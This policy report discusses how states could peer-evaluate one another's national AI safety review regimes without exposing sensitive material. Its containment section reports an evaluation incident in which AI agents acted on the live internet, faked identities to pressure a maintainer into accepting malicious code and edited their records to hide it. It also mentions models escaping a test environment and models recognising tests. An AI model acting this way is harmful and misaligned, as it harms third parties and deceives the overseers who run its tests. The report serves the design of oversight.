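# Peer evaluation of national AI safety review regimes without revealing sensitive details

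## What a national AI safety review regime is and why other states want proof that it works

A national AI safety review regime is the set of laws, public bodies and procedures by which a state tests the most capable AI models and acts on the results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines these frontier models as highly capable general-purpose systems that can perform many tasks. Only a few companies, the developers, build them. Since 2023 a growing number of governments have set up national evaluators, public bodies that test the models or oversee the testing. In peer evaluation, practitioners from other states assess a whole review regime against an agreed standard, much as states already review one another's nuclear and aviation regulators.

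A model evaluation is an experiment. The evaluator chooses a question, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then gives the model relevant tasks and scores its answers. Evaluators also attack the safeguards by trying to get help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. The results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. A model that looks harmless when asked a few plain questions may look dangerous when given software tools and many attempts. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator failed to find it. A foreign government that sees only the score cannot tell which, so the evaluator's competence matters to people outside the country.

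### Who tests frontier models, and with what powers

Marta Granados Hernández, who profiled the UK AI Security Institute for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, considers it ahead of the others. It grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body to get access. Within a week it published a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. But it has little legal power. It sees models before release because OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to show them, and it cannot impose a decision on any company or government. The law is not about to change, because the British government wants international agreement on safeguards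 before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The national evaluator in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. An executive order of 2 June 2026 introduced pre-release security reviews for advanced models, according to LatticeFlow AI's *The US and EU Agree*, and CEPA dates a classified benchmarking process to the same month. That summer, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies still granted access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute.

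In 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under a federal regulator's supervision. Another proposal would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that even then CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it once a deadline had passed. The rule would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The administration did reach an agreement with a number of top executives in September, but it dealt mainly with self-regulation, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

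The European Union has the strongest powers of the three on paper. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand information from a developer, evaluate the model, and, as a last resort, fine the company or take the model off the market. A Scientific Panel of 60 members has helped the Commission assess systemic risks since 1 June 2026. In November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there were, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

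In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers doubted that the Commission could check the answers it receives. They argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about such things as computing power and evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, tied the depth of access to both the rigour of an evaluation and the confidence that others can place in the findings.

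China also has an institute, founded after 2024 like those of Germany, Brazil and Israel. Its legal powers come instead from the interim measures on generative AI that China adopted in 2023, which require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if the services they offer to the public could sway opinion. Foreign governments have no agreed way to find out how thorough these assessments, or the classified American ones, are.

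Comparing statutes would therefore mislead. Peer reviewers in other fields separate technical compliance, which means having the required laws, powers and procedures on paper, from effectiveness, which means achieving the intended results. The Commission would do better than the UK institute on technical compliance today, where the institute would do badly, but the institute has achieved results. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were gone by the release. An outsider would also want to know how many flaws the institute missed, which this record doesn't show.

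### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The group has since dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and has narrowed its remit accordingly. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the network has refocused on the science behind evaluation, with Britain as its coordinator for 2026.

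Its members compare methods, run some joint tests, and record what they agree on. After workshops in San Diego in 2025, they agreed that evaluators should specify an evaluation's purpose before running it. Evaluators should also report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, include estimates of uncertainty, and use checks such as reading transcripts to make sure nothing went wrong in the test itself. They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, because the two require different amounts of elicitation.

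The members did not agree on disclosure. A full description of a test can help someone reproduce the dangerous capability it was meant to detect, and the UK AI Security Institute lists what to share and what to withhold among the open questions. This question is particularly awkward for anyone who hopes to judge an evaluator from outside.

The Network's stated remit does not include having members examine one another's regimes. A national evaluator could follow every point of the San Diego consensus and its government could still ignore its findings, which a discussion of methods would not reveal. As of early December 2026, no international body appears to peer-evaluate whole AI review regimes, although researchers have proposed a body that would certify jurisdictions.

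### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who call for "verification" of AI may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether a particular model is safe, which the UK institute's report on Mythos addressed. The second is whether a developer keeps its promises. To answer this, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information verify a company's safety and security claims and examine the models it uses only internally as well as those it sells. The third is whether a state's own checking is any good. Peer evaluation is one way to answer this, by examining the state's statutes, budget, staff and test procedures, and how officials responded to bad test results.

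Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A sound regime will sometimes find that a model is dangerous, and models under a weak regime may cause no harm for years because the developers were careful or because nobody tried to misuse them. A foreign team judging the UK institute would learn a limited amount by repeating the Mythos evaluation, and more by asking how the institute would have noticed an error in its own result.

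The difference also matters for secrecy. Much of the evidence about a model consists of sensitive details, meaning information whose release could aid misuse, expose trade secrets or harm national security. Examples include the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), dangerous test questions and unpatched flaws. A team needs a good deal of this information to retest a model, but it can often assess the original testers with less.

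### Why a government's word is not enough

Few states can test a frontier model themselves. Komaitis (2026) observes in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that the companies that build the models control much of the computing power, expertise and access, so governments risk depending on them for the evidence needed to regulate them. The alternative is to rely on another state's evaluator. According to CEPA, governments are reluctant to take either the developers' word or secret American test results on trust. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept an American, industry-funded body as an arbiter of international standards.

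Harm from AI systems crosses borders. In 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a library of models and data that developers around the world use. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur. When one state's evaluator misses a fault, the damage may well occur in a country that had no say in the testing.

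Allies and rivals have different reasons to ask for proof. An ally wants to use the review's results and avoid the expense of repeating the tests. CEPA warns that if states don't accept each other's results, companies face a patchwork of overlapping regimes with confusing standards. A rival worries about what the other side is building. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees a real risk of an "AI arms race" and thinks that trusted, visible and confidential ways to verify claims about frontier AI could help keep tensions from escalating.

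### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an initiative he led with the prime minister of Norway. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch, but nobody signed for the United States, China, Britain or France. By October, signatories came from more than 30 countries. They ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, with qualified evaluators granted sufficient access", and they want countries in every region to have "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution "able to set standards, enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

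Komaitis supports the testing but has doubts about the institution. He would rather build up many national and regional evaluators and connect them, as the internet's incident-response teams have connected since 1990, so that an evaluation in London is comparable with one in Nairobi. Under his scheme, institutes would earn accreditation by showing they have the technical and security capacity to handle frontier systems. This is close to peer evaluation, but it would cover only individual institutes, not the laws and ministries around them.

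Nine states, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in Paris on 9 November. In the text, published by the Government of the Netherlands, they commit to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" under the oversight of national authorities. They name verification among the areas in need of "tangible and immediate results", and see a role for the International Network in making evaluation results more comparable. They also agree to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". This promise is useful but leaves a gap, because the publisher decides what counts as sensitive. The developers make a weaker commitment, to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate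 to the risk". Two weeks later President Macron put the number of signatories at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets.

Macron was speaking by video to a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, where António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on 23 November for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Guterres wanted it to include "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", in Xinhua's wording (*UN chief calls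 for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He added that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned the public's trust because governments held their makers to account.

The last of the autumn's proposals came from Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", including that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise and promised details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

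All four texts provide for an independent check on the developer or the model, but none provides for a check on the state that carries it out. The Finnish and Norwegian call could most easily include one, since its signatories do not specify what the new institution would verify. This omission matters in practice for Burnham's offer, because a government that accepts help from the UK institute has to decide how far to trust the institute.

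### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

If a review body existed and a state passed its review, how much another government should revise its opinion would depend on how often a weak regime would also pass.

An undecided government might give a regime a 50% chance of being sound, as if it were one of 200 regimes, half sound and half weak. If 90% of sound regimes and 60% of weak ones pass the review, 90 of the 150 that pass are sound. A pass therefore raises the government's estimate only from 50% to 60%, which hardly justifies the expense. If the review were harder to bluff and only 20% of weak regimes passed, 90 of the 110 that passed would be sound, and a pass would raise the estimate to 82%.

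The general rule is Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in the form of odds. Multiply the odds that the regime is sound by the pass rate of sound regimes divided by the pass rate of weak ones. The lenient review multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the strict one by 4.5, whatever the government believed at the outset. Where it ends up still depends on where it began:

| Belief before the review | After a pass, if 60% of weak regimes pass | After a pass, if 20% of weak regimes pass |
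|---|---|---|
| 20% (a suspicious rival) | 27% | 53% |
| 50% (undecided) | 60% | 82% |
| 80% (a friendly ally) | 86% | 95% |

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI, but the arithmetic still gives some guidance on design. Nearly all the gain comes from failing more weak regimes. Even if every sound regime passed the lenient review, a pass would raise the undecided government's confidence only to 62.5%. For a rival, the strict review is close to the minimum that would be useful, and even then a pass leaves the rival with little better than even odds that the regime is sound.

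A weak regime will have a written policy, because one is easy to produce. It will have more trouble handing over a file that the reviewers chose themselves from last year's evaluations, or finding a flaw that somebody else has planted in a model. Such evidence tends to involve sensitive details, and if the assessed state is allowed to withhold whatever it likes, the pass rate of weak regimes rises back towards 60%.

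## Setting the standard against which a regime is judged

Reviewers cannot fail a weak regime until the participating states agree on what a sound one looks like. Each government will want a standard that resembles its own arrangements. The EU could insist that a regime must be able to fine a developer, while Britain could insist that it must have found vulnerabilities before a release. Either rule would favour the state that proposed it, and the others would learn little from it about whether to trust that state's results.

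### Rules on paper and results in practice

The standard has to cover both technical compliance and effectiveness, which need different evidence. Reviewers can check technical compliance mostly by reading documents. To judge effectiveness, they have to learn whether the national evaluator finds dangerous capabilities in time and whether anyone then acts. The Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' defences against money laundering, rates compliance and effectiveness separately.

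A regime can easily comply with a standard without being effective. Suppose a state requires developers to hand over every frontier model 30 days before release and lets its regulator ban any of them. The regulator has six technical staff, runs public benchmarks with default prompts, and reports after the model has gone on sale. If every model passes, the regime's record looks the same from abroad as that of a competent regime in a year when all the models were harmless.

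The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the opposite problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge it "highly effective", partly because evaluators abroad have adopted its tools. But labs give AISI access to their models voluntarily, and in September 2026 the White House asked the leading labs to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The administration later dropped the request, as reported in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and access resumed after 17 days. AISI's staff were no less skilled during those 17 days, but they could not count on seeing the next American model.

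A British statute might not have spared them, since American developers also have to maintain good relations with the US government. Still, an ally that relies on AISI's results would want to know how easily AISI could lose access to models. Legal powers matter here mainly because they help good results last. The standard should therefore cover both legal powers and results, with each reported separately, because a single average would let a state make up for poor testing by passing more laws.

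### How American and European medicines inspectors came to accept each other

Medicines regulators have already worked through this problem. A factory that sells drugs in both the US and Europe has to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European authorities, and the two sometimes inspected the same well-run plant in the same year. They had agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections, but they never fully implemented that agreement, according to *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). In 2017 they amended it and spelled out how each side would judge the other.

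The *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex*, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, sets seven criteria for authorities that inspect drug factories. An authority must have the legal power to inspect factories against a standard of good manufacturing practice. It must manage conflicts of interest ethically, be able to evaluate and mitigate risks, and maintain appropriate oversight of the factories in its territory. It must have sufficient resources and use them. It must employ trained inspectors who can recognise practices that may harm patients, and it must have the tools to protect the public from poor-quality drugs. The FDA calls an authority that meets all seven criteria "capable".

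Most of these criteria concern what an authority does, so reading its statutes could not show whether it met them. In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe the internal audits that the EU uses to check that its national authorities work consistently. The auditors use 78 indicators, according to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023). Most come from a cooperation scheme of more than 50 medicines regulators, and the EU has added some of its own. The auditors also watch national inspectors examine a factory, and FDA staff observed the auditors as they did this.

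After the audit, the FDA made its own assessment from a fixed package of documents. Each authority sent the full audit report with any corrective measures, a conflict-of-interest questionnaire signed by one of its senior officials, and its most recent inventory of factories. It also sent four inspection reports, including the one from the observed inspection, and the training files of every inspector who worked on them. A 2012 law lets the FDA share certain trade secrets in return. The FDA had 70 days to decide once it had a translation. The USTR text does not specify who picks the three unobserved inspections, but in an AI review the reviewers should pick them.

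The FDA assessed every national authority separately, even though all of them apply the same EU law, because that law leaves each country some discretion over implementation. Authorities can therefore match in technical compliance but differ in effectiveness. The FDA recognised a first group, including France, Italy and Spain, on 1 November 2017. Germany followed on 26 June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July 2019. The annex would have lapsed on 15 July if the FDA had not finished. Once the FDA had recognised every authority, European importers could stop repeating quality tests on each batch of American medicine, so the whole EU had an interest in the slowest member being recognised.

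The EU also assessed the FDA, through a similar audit and a comparison of the two sides' legislation. EMA dates the favourable result to June 2017, while the FDA dates it to July. The Americans looked for a "capable" authority and the Europeans for an "equivalent" one, but they applied the same seven criteria, and under both definitions the other side's procedures need not be identical to one's own. An equivalent system has to be comparable enough for its inspection documents to give the other side adequate information.

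This rule, that capable does not mean identical, made the agreement workable because neither side had to rewrite its law. A side that accepts a report relies on its factual findings but can still draw its own conclusion and take different enforcement action. Governments could treat AI evaluations the same way. Japan might accept a British finding that a model can help a novice attack a power grid and still decide for itself whether to allow the model on sale.

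Recognition also spread slowly between types of product. The agreement became operational for veterinary medicines on 30 May 2023, when the FDA recognised 16 countries' authorities. The FDA completed the remaining assessments on 29 May 2026. In many countries, including Austria, Denmark and Ireland, the same agency handles human and animal medicines, but the FDA still assessed those agencies again for veterinary medicines. By analogy, a national evaluator that has proved itself in cybersecurity should not be recognised automatically in biology. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in third countries. Human vaccines were still outside the arrangement in June 2026.

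Every EU authority eventually passed, which is informative only if the weak candidates had to improve first. Under the agreement, the assessing side must explain a negative decision in enough detail for the authority to correct the fault, and can then reassess it. EMA lists the dates of recognition but not what any authority had to correct. However, the FDA reports that duplicate inspections have become the exception, which suggests that its own officials believed the result.

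### Nine criteria for an AI regime

The medicines criteria on legal power, conflicts of interest, resources, skilled staff and the tools to act carry over to AI with little change. Other criteria need to be added because a frontier model's test results depend on how well testers elicit its capabilities, and because an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools and works through a task by itself, can do damage during testing.

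Canada's AI safety institute asks evaluators to share enough information for others to understand and trust a result (*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department, ISED). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this approach as "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. The table applies this division between what to share and what to withhold to a whole regime.

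| Criterion | Evidence a state can show without sensitive details | Evidence that contains sensitive details |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to obtain models | Statute or access agreement; share of frontier models received before release, and how many days before | Correspondence about unreleased models |
| Independence | Sources of funding; rules on appointment and dismissal; number of staff who stood aside because of a conflict | Individuals' finances; records of pressure in a particular case |
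| Staff skill | Headcount by specialism; vacancies and departures; training records | Security vetting files; staff members' work on dangerous tasks |
| Depth of access | Checklist for each model: safeguards off, further training allowed, reasoning visible, weights available | The model itself; the developer's internal documents |
| Test methods | Protocols; scoring rules; error rates of automated graders; margins of error | Dangerous questions and answers; full transcripts |
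| Elicitation | Staff hours, attempts and computing power per test; how scores rose with effort | Prompts and training methods that brought out the capability |
| Containment of tests | Rules on internet access; who can stop a test; time taken to stop one in a drill | Network plans; weaknesses in the test environment; raw incident logs |
| Influence on release decisions | Dates of findings and releases; number of findings that led to a change or delay | Advice on a particular unreleased model; intelligence reports |
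| Follow-up after release | Retesting schedule; flaws open and closed; median time to repair | Descriptions of unpatched flaws; confidential incident reports |

Reviewers can learn much about a regime's legal power and independence from public evidence. That evidence is weaker for test methods and elicitation, where a well-written protocol may describe work that nobody did. Reviewers can partly make up for this by asking for figures that are hard to invent. For example, an evaluator that claims serious elicitation should be able to show how the score changed between the first attempt and the hundredth, without revealing what the model produced. Even totals that look harmless need some care, because "one model delayed" identifies the model if there was only one release that month.

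The standard should describe the outcome and leave the means open, in keeping with the rule that capable does not mean identical. For legal power, it could require that the national evaluator reliably receives frontier models early enough for its findings to affect the release. The EU might meet this by statute and Britain by agreement, though British officials would have to explain the 17 days. A criterion worded this loosely, however, could let a state argue that almost any arrangement meets it. The medicines regulators guarded against this by letting procedures differ but requiring every authority to send its audit report, inspection reports and training files.

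Reviewers should also not add up the nine marks, because a failure at one stage can waste good work at the others. Suppose an evaluator receives 90% of frontier models before release, detects the danger in 80% of the dangerous ones it tests, and gets somebody to act on 70% of those findings. If these rates are independent, the regime deals with 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of dangerous models. Perfect access would raise that only to 56%, whereas getting action on 90% of findings would raise it to 65%. These figures are invented, but they show why reviewers should spend more time on a state's weakest criterion than on its average mark.

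### What the existing guidance covers

Two documents offer ready-made wording for part of the standard. The first is NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models from NIST, the American standards institute. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and conceded in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The second is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first best practice guidance from the International Network (NAAIMES), completed in July 2026. It builds on the NIST draft and adds detail, especially on elicitation.

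Some of NAAIMES's advice would make a good checklist for reviewers. If an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompts until a model does well on certain questions, then reports the score on those same questions, the score partly reflects the adjustments. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploration, typically 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. A reviewer could check this from the time stamps and item numbers in the logs, without reading any dangerous questions.

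Following the other recommendations leaves similar evidence. Evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, the settings and the exact version of the test code. Where one language model grades another's answers, they should compare a sample of the grades with human judgement. They should report any output in which the model mentions being tested, since it may behave differently in ordinary use. They should also check that the model is running at its full capability, because a faulty installation can lower its scores unnoticed.

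NAAIMES has a narrow scope, though. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also excludes the interpretation of results and the design of new tests. These exclusions cover much of the work that governments value a national evaluator for. AISI was testing safeguards when it found vulnerabilities in GPT-5 before the model's release, and its cyber tests use agents. An evaluator could follow the guidance fully without doing either kind of testing.

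The guidance's intended audience partly explains the gaps. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents the guidance as help for third-party evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. NAAIMES refers readers who want to test agents to other publications, and its members plan to focus particularly on agents next. In NIST's consultation, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reported research on how reliably agents perform.

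Neither document defines a sound regime. They help an evaluator who already has a model and a question to run a test properly, so they cover the rows on test methods and elicitation and a little of the row on containment. The NAAIMES guidance does not cover how to obtain an unreleased model, what to do if a minister pressures an evaluator's staff, or who must act on a bad result. AISI has begun work on technical practices that might later inform formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concerns what developers should do. States would have to write the regime-level criteria themselves and could attach the network's guidance as an annex on method.

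### Why containment belongs among the criteria

The Australian government published the network's guidance on 24 July 2026. The next day, AI agents in an AISI cyber test began to act against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents try to break into them and find a protected piece of data. It did 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

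In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on alert people.

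AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, so they did not break out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some task instructions contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI's general-purpose monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because an agent was sending data through Tor, which disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff shut everything down within an hour. AISI wrote that it had once judged the risk of open access acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

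A reviewer who checked AISI's logs and margins of error in June might have found them excellent and missed all of this. The NAAIMES guidance advises evaluators to turn off internet access where it is not essential, but mainly to stop models from looking up answers. To catch the weakness, a reviewer would have had to ask who approves internet access, when they last reconsidered it, whether anyone watches a test as it runs, and how quickly AISI can stop it. AISI could have answered all four questions without disclosing a model or a test question.

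Foreign reviewers might not have asked about AISI's configuration, which AISI describes as common practice in frontier evaluations, because they may well have been using the same one at home. AISI would have met a standard that required evaluators to follow normal practice. The criterion should be closer to the one AISI (2026) set out in October, that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether the models "behave as expected".

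Other states have a practical reason to care about containment, besides the risk of harm across borders. A government that shares a model or a dangerous test with a foreign evaluator relies on that evaluator's security. An evaluator that loses control of a test may also lose its access to models, and without access its skill at elicitation is of little use.

The incident also produced evidence in AISI's favour. AISI published its own account within a week, told GitHub, where the agent had acted, and said it intended to have METR, an independent evaluator, carry out a review. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to tighten internet access, monitor tests in real time and reassess how it designs them. By 1 October it had made these changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment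 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Reviewers should mark the original lapse under containment but also give credit for how AISI handled it, because counting only the lapse would give other evaluators a reason not to disclose their own.

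### Whether the science is mature enough

Some researchers would object, with good evidence, that setting a standard is premature because nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model well enough to write one. A successful test proves that a model can do at least what the test required, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that it is unclear how well a capability shown in one setting carries over to another. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, for the finding that current techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. After their San Diego workshops, the network's members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but AISI reported that best practice for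 doing so was not yet settled.

The medicines case is only partly reassuring, because American and European inspectors worked to largely harmonised rules on how to make a drug, and AI evaluators have no rules as settled as those. Reviewers therefore cannot certify that a regime will catch dangerous models. A state that advertised a good review as proof that its regime will catch them would be misusing the review.

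Peer reviewers can still judge process, competence and candour. They can check whether the evaluator followed its own protocol, which is a question of fact. They can test competence by giving the staff a model with a known ability and seeing whether they bring it out. Both judgements would still hold if evaluation methods changed, since an institute with skilled staff and honest records is better placed to adopt a new technique.

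Candour means stating what a result does not rule out. *Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper, argues that regulation needs evaluators to make their assumptions explicit. In its account, an evaluator first works out how a system could cause harm and then designs proxy tasks, which stand in for the real ones. This assumes that the list of harms is complete and that a model that fails the proxy would also fail the real task, and either assumption may be wrong. A reviewer can ask for both assumptions, and the reasons for them, in writing, even when nobody knows whether they are correct.

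Some of the uncertainty can be quantified. If an evaluator runs a test *n* times and never sees a certain behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, provided the runs are independent. An institute that saw no unsanctioned actions in 43 runs could therefore rule out only rates above roughly 7%. If it reports that the model "does not take unsanctioned actions", it has overclaimed, and a reviewer can establish that from the number of runs and the number of unsanctioned actions observed. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open problem, so a candid institute would add that the true rate may exceed 7%.

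The science is immature, which is a reason to revise the standard often. The medicines agreement requires an audit of each recognised European authority every five to six years. A judgement about internet access by AISI, one of the most experienced national evaluators in the world, went out of date sooner than that. States could adopt a first version of the criteria for a year or two, then rewrite the rows on methods, elicitation and containment as the network publishes more. The rows on independence and legal power should need less rewriting, because they depend less on what the models can do.

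## Deciding what reviewers may see

Much of the evidence on the nine criteria is in files that a national evaluator cannot freely share with foreign reviewers. Weak regimes will pass if reviewers accept every refusal to share, but no state will take part if reviewers demand everything. The participating states therefore have to agree beforehand who may see which kinds of material. They should decide this largely by considering who would be harmed by a leak.

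### Who a leak would harm

Model weights and training methods belong to the developer, which would lose money if a competitor obtained them. Stolen weights also endanger other people, because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Reviewers hardly need to see the weights or training methods. They are judging the evaluators, and they can confirm from an access log that the evaluators worked with the weights.

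Test sets for dangerous abilities could harm people outside the review if they leaked. Questions on biological weapons or cyberattacks may come with detailed answers, and the more realistic the test is, the more useful those answers are to an attacker. A leak could also spoil the test, since later models may learn the answers in training. Elicitation techniques carry a similar risk, because a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability in testing may also work for a criminal.

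A flaw in a model endangers its users until the developer repairs it. Reviewers can often avoid adding to this risk by asking to see flaws that the developer fixed last year. They need to be careful even with these, because an attack that no longer works on one model may still work on another, or on downloaded copies that nobody can repair.

A regime may also use intelligence, such as a report that a terrorist group is trying to misuse a certain model. A leak could expose the source, and if an ally supplied the report, the assessed state cannot pass it on without that ally's consent.

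Information about the evaluator's own weak spots is the hardest to decide on. Officials can legitimately withhold a list of gaps in a test environment because it would help an intruder, but they may also withhold it just to avoid embarrassment. Reviewers need this information more than any other, and they cannot easily tell which reason is behind a refusal.

Trade secrets and dangerous knowledge also need different protection. If a reviewer leaks a trade secret, the developer can sue, and a court can award damages that roughly match the loss. The threat of a lawsuit should deter most reviewers from leaking. But damages cannot undo the release of a method for making a virus more transmissible, and the victims would not be parties to the contract. Dangerous knowledge is better protected by limiting how many people see it. If each person with a copy had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance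 of a leak would be about 6% for a team of six and almost 40% for fifty officials across ten governments.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, used a similar sorting for the British and American institutes, arguing that they should share some categories of information with the international network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Deciding case by case suits institutes that share information voluntarily. In a peer evaluation, though, the assessed state would be deciding whether to disclose information about itself, so the participants should settle as many doubtful cases as possible before the review begins.

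Peer reviewers would also have information to protect from the national evaluator. If they bring a model with a planted flaw to test whether the evaluator can detect it, the test is worthless once the evaluator knows what the flaw is. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluators also have information to protect from the companies they examine, and that current methods serve them poorly.

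### How Common Criteria members review one another's certifiers

In IT security, states already review one another's work on confidential technology. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. A vendor hires a licensed laboratory to examine the product, its design documents and sometimes its source code. The laboratory reports to a national certification body, which checks the work and issues a certificate. The other member states of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept that certificate. A government that buys a firewall certified abroad therefore relies on a certifier it does not supervise.

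A state that wants to issue certificates under the arrangement must first pass a "shadow certification". Common Criteria's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) calls for at least two qualified experts to prepare, visit the applicant and write a report. They concentrate on how the applicant oversees its laboratories. The applicant should apply its usual oversight principles during the exercise, so the experts see something close to its ordinary work.

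Once a state has been admitted, its certification body undergoes periodic assessments. The team again has at least two experts, and its visit lasts up to five days. The experts review the files on at least two certified products and interview at least four certifiers. They choose the interviewees themselves, so the managers cannot put forward only their best people. To protect vendors, the certification body can provide copies of documents with the proprietary details removed, and the experts sign non-disclosure agreements. If the experts find faults, the body has six months to fix them.

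This is workable because the experts read the certifier's records, not the vendor's underlying evidence. They can see what the certifier asked the laboratory about a firewall, whether the answers were adequate, and who resolved a disagreement, all without the firewall's source code. If the certifier approved every laboratory report without asking a question, the file would be suspicious whatever the product was.

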